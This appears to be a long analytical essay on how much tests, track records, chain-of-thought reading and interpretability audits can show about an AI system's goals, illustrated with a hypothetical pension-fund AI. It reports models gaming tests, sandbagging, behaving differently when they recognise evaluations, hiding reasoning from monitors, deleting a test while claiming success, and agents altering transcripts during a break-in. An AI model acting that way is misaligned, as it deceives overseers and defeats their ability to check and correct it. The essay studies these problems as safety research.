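In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) draws a similar conclusion from the history of medicine. Some critics want a diagnostic system, or the doctor who relies on it, to justify each recommendation from knowledge of causes in the body. London replies that medicine often fails this test. Because the drugs worked, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and kept using lithium to steady psychiatric patients' moods even though how it does so is still uncertain.

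A good explanation can mislead. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. This seemed sensible because irregular beats often come before sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo. By 1991 it had recorded 63 deaths among 755 patients who took the drugs and 26 among 743 who took the placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but they also increased deaths, which doctors could discover only by counting the deaths.

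An official who accepted this view would stop asking why the system had sold the forests and would instead ask how many decisions it had made and how often they had turned out well.

### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests of a system and sees no failures. If the system really fails at a rate p, the probability of such a clean run is

(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

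The chance of passing all 10,000 tests falls to 5% when the failure rate, p, is about 0.0003. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test runs, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. For other large numbers of clean tests, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

If people use the system ten million times a day, that limit still allows 3,000 failures a day. The developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure to lower that to one a day. The pension system makes only about 10,000 decisions a year, so the original limit would allow three bad decisions a year. Whether the agency could accept that depends on how serious they were.

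Testing is very good at finding common faults. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports OpenAI's estimate that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks. At that rate, 1,200 tests on similar tasks would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one case, and 10,000 would reveal 25 on average.

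The calculation depends on two assumptions that developers can easily break. The first is that the tests are independent. If a developer makes 100 small variations of each of 100 scenarios, and the system handles all the variations of a scenario alike, the 10,000 tests give only as much evidence as 100 independent tests. The limit is then about 3%, or 300,000 failures a day.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. If one use in a thousand is of a kind the tests left out, such as a request made during a banking crisis, the tests put no upper bound on the failure rate for those uses. The system could fail in all of them as well as in 3 in 10,000 of the others, or about 13,000 failures a day. Drug trials have the same weakness when they exclude pregnant women or the very old, and doctors then have to guess how the drug will affect those patients.

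### Different goals behind the same behaviour

People can use computational reliabilism to decide when to believe a system's results. But a record of sound trades is only weak evidence of the system's goal, because other goals could have produced the same record.

In 2022 Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simple video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one game, CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level full of obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped over the pits and avoided the monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers trained another agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the agent later headed for that corner even when the cheese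 was elsewhere.

The researchers called this failure goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent's skills carry over to new situations but its developers' intended goal does not. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards in every training level. The researchers could learn which of these the agent had picked up from a handful of levels with the coin in the middle, but not from another million levels like those in training. They also found that placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it.

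The pension agency could use this method. If it suspected that its system was pursuing a high reported balance instead of solvency, it could simulate a crash in which the fund could protect its payments only by admitting a large loss. But the agency would have to think of the rival goal first. The coin and the right-hand wall are easy to tell apart on a screen, and the researchers had designed the levels. A system trained on much of the world's text and on thousands of kinds of tasks might have picked up a goal that nobody at the agency would think to test for.

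*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, describes a harder case. An AI system protects a diamond in a vault by operating complicated locks and machinery, and the owner watches through a camera. The developers reward the system whenever the camera shows the diamond in its place. A system that keeps the diamond safe earns the reward, but so does one that lets a thief take it and puts a photograph in front of the lens. If the owner added a second camera or a set of scales, training would reward any plan the system found that fooled those as well.

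Asking the system where the diamond is may not help. Suppose the developers train it to answer questions about the vault, using cases in which they know the truth. It could answer every training question correctly by reporting either what its internal model of the vault implies or what a person looking at the screen would believe. These methods give different answers only when the camera image misleads the person, and in those cases the developers can't tell which answer to reward.

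For the pension agency, the reported balance serves the same purpose as the camera in the earlier example. An auditor can count the money in the accounts today, but nobody can yet check whether the payments due in 2060 will be made.

An AI model can already pass a coding test without doing the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol often did this when METR tried to measure the longest tasks, in hours of human work, that it could complete half the time. According to Transformer, the result was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that broke the rules or exploited loopholes as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure a sound measurement.

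Anthropic has deliberately produced a model whose ordinary good behaviour was misleading. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. In alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading, it did no worse than the regular model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible, so a tester who left out that cue would have passed the model.

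### Models that recognise a test

London's comparison with drugs is weakest at this point. The expectations of patients and doctors can affect a trial's results, so researchers often conceal from both who is taking the drug. But aspirin itself acts on the same enzyme whether or not the patient is in a trial. A language model, by contrast, can represent the difference between a test and real use, and its behaviour can depend on that difference.

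A machine doesn't have to be intelligent to behave well only when it is being tested. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have revealed the difference. Researchers found it by measuring the exhaust of cars in ordinary traffic. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, but an AI model might learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

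Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports an early measurement from 2025. Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, where human reviewers scored 0.996. The models also labelled too many transcripts as tests.

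OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that later models are better at noticing artificial data, inconsistencies in simulated tools, and obstacles that look planted to provoke a reaction. A test that seemed realistic to one generation may be obviously artificial to the next. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi, the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

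The best evidence on whether this matters comes from OpenAI, which can observe its models in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behave in a safety test and in comparable real situations, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The test measures whether an agent respects a warning it encounters in the middle of a long task.

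Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models behaved worse when they recognised a test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, though many people would expect them to behave better. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a suspected test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

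The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than their suspicion that they were being tested. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting instructions planted by an attacker. An agent that mistakes a genuine warning for an attacker's trick has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right objective raised the success rate substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it.

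The result is partly reassuring, since the test made these models look less safe than they were. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI concludes that the test is still useful for comparing models. But the test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and there were only six models. Exame (2026) adds that the percentages count written suspicions, which don't prove that a model deliberately hid anything. The percentages also leave out cases in which a model recognised the test but didn't write that it had.

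A smaller experiment found a change in the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told in an added line that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

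The two studies may be more consistent than they look. Hsu and Arnesen's models did not respond merely to being in a test, while the line that peralice added also hinted at what the test was measuring. If models respond to their guess about what a test measures, the test can make them look better or worse behaved than they are, and a developer can't correct for the error without knowing what the model guessed.

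Models might also deliberately do badly in tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that a model could hold back to improve its chances of deployment or to attract less monitoring. Anthropic also thinks models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

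### How far the odds can shift

None of this makes good behaviour worthless as evidence about goals. A clean test counts in favour of the intended goal if a system with a different goal might have failed it. Let d be the probability of such a failure in each test, and suppose that a system with the intended goal always passes. After n independent clean tests, the odds that the system has the intended goal have grown by a factor of

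1 ÷ (1 − d)ⁿ.

If a system with the wrong goal would pass every test, as in CoinRun levels with the coin at the right, clean tests don't change the odds that its goal is the intended one, however many the developer runs. If such a system would have a 1% chance of failing each test, 300 clean tests multiply those odds by about 20.

This falls sharply when a system can recognise tests. The table compares three invented cases. In each, a system with the wrong goal has a 1% chance of failing any test it does not recognise, and it always passes the tests it does recognise.

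| Clean tests | Wrong-goal systems never recognise a test | They recognise four tests in five | One wrong-goal system in five recognises every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 20 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 | 7.4 | 5.0 |

In the last column the factor can never exceed 5, even after a billion tests, because a fifth of the wrong-goal systems would pass them all. Passing every test could therefore raise confidence that a system has the intended goal from 50% to at most 83%, or from 90% to at most 98%. Nobody knows the true figures for any existing model, but the table suggests that a developer gains more from making tests harder to recognise than from running more of them.

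Varying the tests makes it more likely that the intended goal and some other goal will lead to different actions, as moving the coin did. It also gives a model less chance to learn what a test looks like. OpenAI now uses AI agents as auditors, which alter a task, watch how the model responds and adjust their next attempt. These audits have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. They can uncover failures too rare for ordinary tests to find, though a model may still recognise the altered task as artificial.

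Commercial incentives can make some misbehaviour less likely before any testing starts. A developer whose system steals credentials will lose customers, so it has good reason to train that behaviour away, though this pressure works only on misbehaviour that customers can see. Training can change behaviour a great deal. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes teaching two models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, meaning the deliberate withholding or distortion of relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI cautions that the models may also have become better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may have been confined to tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that models' awareness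 of being evaluated has already influenced the results of such tests.

Records of real use avoid much of the problem of systems behaving differently when tested, just as measuring exhaust on the road caught Volkswagen. They also reveal faults, so a clean record is some evidence of good behaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them and of overstating success in a similar share. In one case, an agent deleted a test it could not convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. But such records are mostly private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see them. Developers therefore hold the most informative evidence about their own products.

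The value of a long record depends on how often it includes situations in which the goals conflict. Suppose each year has a 5% chance of a market in which a system pursuing the reported balance would visibly damage the pension fund. The chance of fifteen years without such a market is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. Fifteen years without visible damage would then multiply the odds in favour of the intended goal by about 2.2, raising an official's confidence from 50% to 68%. If the damage took thirty years to become visible, the factor would be 1, and she could learn nothing about the system's goal from the fund's punctual payments.

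## Reading what a system writes and what it computes

The official can't tell from punctual payments whether the pension system pursues solvency or the reported balance, but might be able to tell from its reasoning. A model that sold the forests to improve the reported balance may have written down that reason while it worked. Even if it didn't, whatever made it favor the balance must be somewhere in its weights.

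### Why hard problems leave a written trace

There is a technical reason to expect some real working in a chain of thought. Nearly all leading language models use a design called the Transformer, which produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For each new token, numbers pass upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers have computed, but nothing passes back down. A result at the top can re-enter at the bottom only as a written token, which the model reads on its next pass. If the stack has L layers and the model writes n tokens before its answer, the longest series of steps in which each depends on the one before is roughly

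L × (n + 1).

Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer does one step. The official asks what the fund will hold in forty years. Each year's balance depends on the last and takes ten steps to work out, so the whole calculation takes 400 steps in sequence. Unless the model knows a shortcut, it has to write at least three tokens of working before it answers, and in practice many more, because one token carries very little information.

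*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for reading this text on that limit. About forty researchers signed the paper, from universities, government and rival companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They claim that on sufficiently hard tasks a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. The first claim follows from the Transformer's design. The second is an observation about today's models, which learned from human writing and mostly use words as people do, though a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings.

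Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they could do it without writing. The paper gives examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. Training did little to discourage such statements, because developers who use reinforcement learning mostly base the reward on the final answer, not on the written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that reading a model's chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching its actions and outputs alone.

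A model's tendency to write out its reasoning is less dependable than its need to do so. If a dangerous plan takes more steps than the model can do in one pass, the model has to work through some of it in text, but it may or may not write down a simple plan.

### What the text can leave out

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models hints about how to answer test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer and didn't mention the hint. The equivalent at the pension agency would be a model that writes three pages about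 timber prices before making a sale to improve the quarterly figures.

NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes". That conclusion may be too strong. In 2026 Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps even when the model never mentions it. For example, if a hint points towards heart disease, the model might work through the symptoms of heart disease and settle on it. The written steps would then contribute to the answer, although they would leave out where the idea came from. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

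Korbak and colleagues also caution that experiments like this usually involve simple question answering and don't separate what a model needs to write from what it tends to write. A model can answer many multiple-choice questions in a single pass, so leaving out a hint there doesn't show that it could plan a year of concealed trades without writing anything down. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and trust a chain because it looks innocent. On a hard task, the chain may contain real working while the incriminating part of the reasoning stays in the model's layers. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues say that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain is not strong evidence of safety.

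### How developers could lose this evidence

The same paper calls the opportunity fragile, mainly because developers could destroy it without meaning to. The obvious way is to train on the chain itself. Suppose the pension system's developer notices the model writing about the reported balance and starts deducting points whenever it does. The model would earn the same score whether it stopped pursuing the reported balance or only stopped mentioning it. The worrying sentences would disappear in either case, so the developer could no longer tell which had happened.

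Pressure on the final answer can have a similar but weaker effect, since the same weights produce both the answer and the reasoning. Long training on results alone could also let the text drift from readable English, because the score doesn't reward readability. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible that correcting a model's reasoning directly could sometimes make it much safer, and that this might be worth a small loss of readability. They make no recommendation on whether to show chains of thought to users, since developers embarrassed by what users read might train the text to look respectable.

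A different design could remove the need to write out intermediate steps. A looped Transformer runs its numbers through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If the model in the earlier example went through its 100 layers ten times, it could perform 1,000 steps in sequence, enough to finish the forty-year calculation before writing anything.

OpenAI reportedly used looping in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the safety experts who objected worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique much further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki had himself warned against a race into "unmonitorability". The Next Web's *Astra appears to think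 without showing its work* (2026) notes that people on both sides of the dispute had put their names to the 2025 paper.

### What OpenAI measured in 2026

One of the two quantities OpenAI has tracked is controllability, which is how far a model can shape its chain of thought when a user tells it to. The test gives the model a problem and an instruction about its chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters, and counts how often the model complies. A low score makes the chain of thought better evidence for anyone reading it, because the model has less control over what it shows.

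In March 2026, models scored very low on following instructions about how to write their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* covers 13 models and reports scores of 0.1% to 15.4% for frontier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, at 36.1%. The models did much better when the instruction applied to their final output, scoring 37.8% to 69.3%. When GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", it used the word, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the research paper behind these results, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 5% of the time when told to reason about a genetics problem without writing "chromosome".

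Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the company's newest model, reports a very different result. It compares chains of similar length, because long ones are harder to control. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Astra also solved a physics problem correctly while following an instruction to alternate capital and small letters throughout. The percentages aren't directly comparable with those from March, which mixed chains of different lengths and covered a wider set of tasks, but the differences among the three models are large.

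OpenAI couldn't fully explain the rise. In March, further reinforcement learning had cut one small model's score by more than a factor of ten, but Astra's score rose during that stage of training. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on the chains, and quite confident that the model's architecture hadn't caused the rise. It found that as the score rose, the model also got better at solving problems without writing anything.

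The second quantity, monitorability, is how much a reader can tell from the text about what the model did. To measure it, OpenAI has another model read the chain of thought and answer a question with a known answer, such as whether a hint influenced the result, which theorem a proof relied on, or whether a program cheats its test. In its simplest form, the score is the share of cases the reader correctly flags, out of those it should flag, multiplied by the share it correctly clears, out of those it should clear. A reader that caught 80% and cleared 90% would score 0.72. One that flagged everything would score 0 because it would clear no cases, and one that tossed a coin would score 0.25.

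On average, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most chain lengths. Most of the decline came from shorter or empty chains, which lacked the evidence a reader needed. The gap narrowed for longer chains but remained in a few tests. In one of these, on health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers while the chain gave reasons that looked independent of it. Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, and readers who saw only actions and outputs generally learned more from Astra than from Sol. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* highlights another of the card's findings, that Astra was significantly harder to monitor at most chain lengths even for a reader who saw the chain, the actions and the outputs together.

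*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, or whether a reader can follow the text, from coverage, or whether the text contains the reasoning that mattered. Astra's text was a little less legible in places, but its main weakness was coverage. This may be because the model can do more without writing out its reasoning. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, the length of task it could complete without any written reasoning, measured in human working time, may have grown about tenfold. If so, the model needs the text as working memory for fewer tasks, and that need was the best reason to trust the text.

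None of these figures measures how often a model misbehaves. A model that alternates its capitals on request is following instructions. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that models have sometimes escaped monitoring in tests, though in some of OpenAI's trials greater control over their written reasoning did not make them more successful at it. OpenAI released Astra partly because it respected security restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the evidence for that comes mostly from behaviour in tests, which models increasingly recognise as tests, so OpenAI was relying more on behaviour just as the written reasoning became less able to corroborate it. OpenAI says it won't accept further losses beyond a certain limit without new ways of showing that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. After reading OpenAI's documentation for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi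 concluded that monitoring of this kind has, or will soon have, little value where it matters.

### The price of longer reasoning

In November 2026 OpenAI published a study of how training had changed between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. According to Инк's summary, the study attributes the loss of transparency to causes including the models' greater abilities, design decisions, training methods and the wish to save computing power. In this account, architecture caused part of the loss, while the system card says that architecture did not cause the rise in controllability. Both can be true, because a design that lets a model write less makes its reasoning less visible even if the model has no more control over what it writes.

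Saving computing power is the cause that developers could most easily reverse. OpenAI's earlier research had found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. Suppose the longer chain adds $1 to the cost of each decision. A service that handles ten million requests a day would pay an extra $10 million daily, and its customers would wait longer for answers. The pension system makes 10,000 decisions a year, so the agency would pay an extra $10,000 a year, which a national fund could easily afford if anyone sold the readable system. But developers design their models for the whole market, and most customers don't need explanations for things like restaurant recommendations.

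### The evidence in the Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed how much investigators can depend on written reasoning. Researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what its agents had done. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes their evidence as about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, plus the message board the agents had used. METR could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that the company's own researchers could not either.

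According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said that monitoring chains of thought helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour in its models. The company also believes that the monitoring system it later deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But METR judged that agents had made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out having missed more skilful ones.

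Henry searched the published reports, 91 pages from METR and 51 from OpenAI, for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. As far as the reports show, nobody examined what the main model had computed. Henry, who builds interpretability tools, partly excuses this because the tools are not yet mature enough for episodes of this kind.

### Features, probes and interventions

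Researchers study what a model computes by examining its activations, the numbers that its layers produce while it runs. They often look for a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a concept, as in the chess experiments with AlphaZero. They call such a direction a feature.

Imagine that one layer of the pension model produced only two numbers for each borrower it considered. (A real layer produces thousands.) For borrowers who later defaulted, the average was (3, 1), and for borrowers who repaid, it was (1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives

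v = (2, 0),

which is a candidate for a feature meaning "close to default". A probe is a simple formula that reads such a feature. This one multiplies a borrower's two numbers by those in v and adds the results, which gives 6 for the average defaulter and 2 for the average repayer. A sensible threshold is therefore 4. A new borrower with activations of (2.8, 0.4) scores 5.6, so the probe reports that the model represents this borrower as close to default.

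The probe can be right about that even if the model doesn't use the information. To test whether it does, researchers subtract v from the borrower's activations, which leaves (0.8, 0.4) and a score of 1.6, and let the model continue. If it now keeps a bond that it was going to sell, the feature probably contributed to the decision to sell. They also need to try shifts of the same size in random directions, because a large enough change to the activations might alter the decision whatever it represented.

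This method requires someone to think of the concept "close to default" and collect examples of it. Researchers can avoid both steps by using a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. They then look at what kind of text activates each entry. The dictionary may contain ideas that nobody thought to search for, but the rebuilt list is never exact, so part of the original remains unexplained.

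A model can put some of what it represents into words, and Gurnee and colleagues published work on these verbalizable representations in July 2026. For these representations, an auditor can compare a probe's readings with the model's answers to questions about them and investigate any mismatch.

### The search for a planted goal

The obvious way to test such tools is to hide something in a model and see who finds it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a language model the goal of pleasing the automatic graders used in training, regardless of what users wanted. First they trained it on invented documents claiming that these graders had odd preferences, such as for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they rewarded it for satisfying some of those preferences. The model also satisfied others that it had read about but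 had never been rewarded for, which suggests that it had learned the general goal and not just a list of habits.

Four teams who knew nothing about this then searched the model for anything worrying. Three could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the goal. The successful teams used a mixture of sparse autoencoders, conversations designed to draw the goal out, and searches of the training data.

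This supports giving auditors more than a chat window, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability than it may seem. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show that the weights alone would have been enough. The data contained documents that practically described the goal, and a goal that arises by accident in ordinary training might leave no such documents. Since all the teams examined the same model, which did have a goal to find, the exercise couldn't show how often they would have wrongly reported one in a model without it.

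### Audits of released models

With a released model, the auditors don't know whether there is anything to find. Henry recounts a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model took the wrong action in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. Some came from simple contrasts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" versus the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". The researchers then steered the model away from those directions.

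The model wrote less often that it suspected a test, and steering it along some of the directions made it take the wrong action in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, although most settings gave between 0% and 5%. Random directions had neither effect. A tester who saw only the 100 clean runs would have put the failure rate below about 3%, and the highest rates under steering were two or three times that limit. Anthropic's researchers believe that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and they don't think it had been scheming. Even the steered model's highest failure rate was no worse than its predecessor's rate of about 11%.

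The intervention therefore showed something about how the model's good behaviour depended on its circumstances, but it didn't identify a goal. It also required the model's weights, which an agency that rents its model from a developer would not have.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but few can afford to examine one as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Goodfire, an interpretability company, claims in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. If this holds up, it partly answers Creel's doubt that a neural network has meaningful parts to map. But Goodfire says that its figures come from preliminary audits, that its one graph of a trillion-parameter model is hand-picked, and that it has not begun full audits at that scale. Even if researchers knew what most of the neurons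 respond to, they would not necessarily know the goals of the network as a whole.

### How much interpretability can promise

Dario Amodei made the best-known case for this research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that many of the risks of AI come from its opacity, and that a developer who could look inside a model might find deception or a wrong goal even if the model never acted on it in a test. He hoped for a test like a medical scan that would check each new model for a wide range of faults, and said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. His company, Anthropic, aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He worried that very powerful systems might arrive first.

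Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and has little reason to understate what the field can do, argued in 2025 that it will not reliably find deceptive AI. Existing tools leave part of a model's computation unexplained, and researchers can't tell whether that part is the one that matters. He still wants the research to continue as "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy", because even a method that misses a great deal is useful if it provides some signal and its errors differ from those of other methods. In December 2025 his team wrote that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, those of large models acting in complex environments with long chains of thought.

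Much of the disagreement is about timing and degree. Amodei's period of five to ten years has hardly begun, and researchers have made real progress since 2025. But the evidence so far favours Nanda on the question that matters to an operator today. The successful cases involve a planted goal, a suspicion the model had already stated openly, and preliminary surveys of neurons, while the investigators of the most serious incident of 2026 worked from text.

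Features may also be less stable than their names suggest. Henry mentions a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to encode one simple concept, but the pattern disappeared when researchers tried a different set of texts in 2021. An auditor who kept relying on the original label would have been monitoring the wrong thing. Henry also hasn't yet shown that his probes work against agents that know about them. If a model's goals or circumstances change, the auditor would have to recheck the old labels before relying on them.

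### What "no bad goal found" establishes

Suppose that auditors with full access examine the pension system and report that they found no bad goal. How far this should reassure the official depends on the chance, c, that the audit would have found such a goal if there was one, and the chance, f, that it would have raised a false alarm about a system with the intended goal. A clean report multiplies the odds that the goal is the intended one by

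(1 − f) ÷ (1 − c),

while an alarm multiplies the odds that it is not by

c ÷ f.

If c is 75% and f is 2%, a clean report multiplies the odds in the system's favor by about 4, and an alarm divides them by about 38. An official who was 90% confident in the system beforehand would be about 97% confident after a clean report and about 19% confident after an alarm.

The difference grows when the auditors can follow up what they find, because an alarm gives them a particular feature to examine. They can intervene on the feature and try it on new cases to find out whether it changes what the system does. If this work cuts false alarms from 2% to 0.2%, an alarm becomes ten times as strong as evidence and multiplies the odds by 375. A clean report hardly improves, and still multiplies the odds in the opposite direction by about 4. To strengthen it, the auditors would have to raise c by reading more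 of the model, with no particular feature to guide where they look next.

An auditor who understands only part of a system can therefore confirm a danger more easily than she can rule one out. If she understands a tenth of it, she may happen to find a feature that represents "the balance the ministry will see" and show that suppressing it stops the forestry sale. That would be enough to know that something was wrong. If she finds nothing, the goal may still be in the nine-tenths she doesn't understand.

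If a model represents its goal in many places, an auditor who reads only part of the network might still find it. But a model might not represent its goal as a single concept anywhere. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin may have had no feature meaning "reach the wall", only many small tendencies to move right. An auditor looking for an explicit goal could read the whole network and not recognise one.

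Nobody knows c for a real system, because nobody has a collection of accidental bad goals to test auditors on. Auditors can estimate it by planting goals in copies of the model and counting how many their colleagues find, but this only measures how well they find the kinds of goal that people think of planting. The result also applies only to the weights they examined, so a developer that updates its model every few weeks would have to pay for the exercise each time. The list of planted goals that the auditors missed might be the most useful part of their report for the official.

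## Whether checking can keep pace, and AI systems that check AI systems

Auditing the pension system takes skilled people's time, while running it takes mostly computing power. As computing gets cheaper, the agency could have the system make ten times as many decisions, but it could not quickly find ten times as many auditors. Catalini and colleagues' theory describes a whole economy with this problem.

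### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

In the core version of the theory, every task has a number i between 0 and 1, and a higher number means that the task is harder to automate. Having a machine do the task costs

i ÷ K,

where K combines computing power with the knowledge that machines can draw on. A firm automates the task if this is less than the wage, w. If w is 1 and K is 0.3, machines are cheaper for 30% of tasks. If K doubles, they are cheaper for 60%, and if it doubles again, they are cheaper for all of them.

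Having a person check the result costs

w × t ÷ S,

where t is the time before anyone can see how the work turned out, and S is the checker's experience. The economists count this delay, often seconds for a program but decades for a forestry sale, as a cost because somebody is responsible for any undiscovered mistake in the meantime. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome. K does not appear in this formula, so cheaper computing does nothing to make human checking cheaper.

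A firm will spend at most B on checking a task, so it can check the task only if t is less than (B ÷ w) × S. If B is half of w and the checker has the equivalent of 14 years' experience, the firm can check work whose results appear within seven years. The two costs together divide tasks into four groups.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **A machine is cheaper** | Safe automation | Runaway risk |
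| **A person is cheaper** | Skilled human work | Human work that rests on judgement nobody can test |

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that machines can do more cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. They acknowledge that this measure can understate the danger. Suppose machines are cheaper for 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 60%, but only half of the tasks in the first group are also in the second. The gap is then zero, although half of the automated tasks are too expensive to check.

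### Why a firm leaves work unchecked

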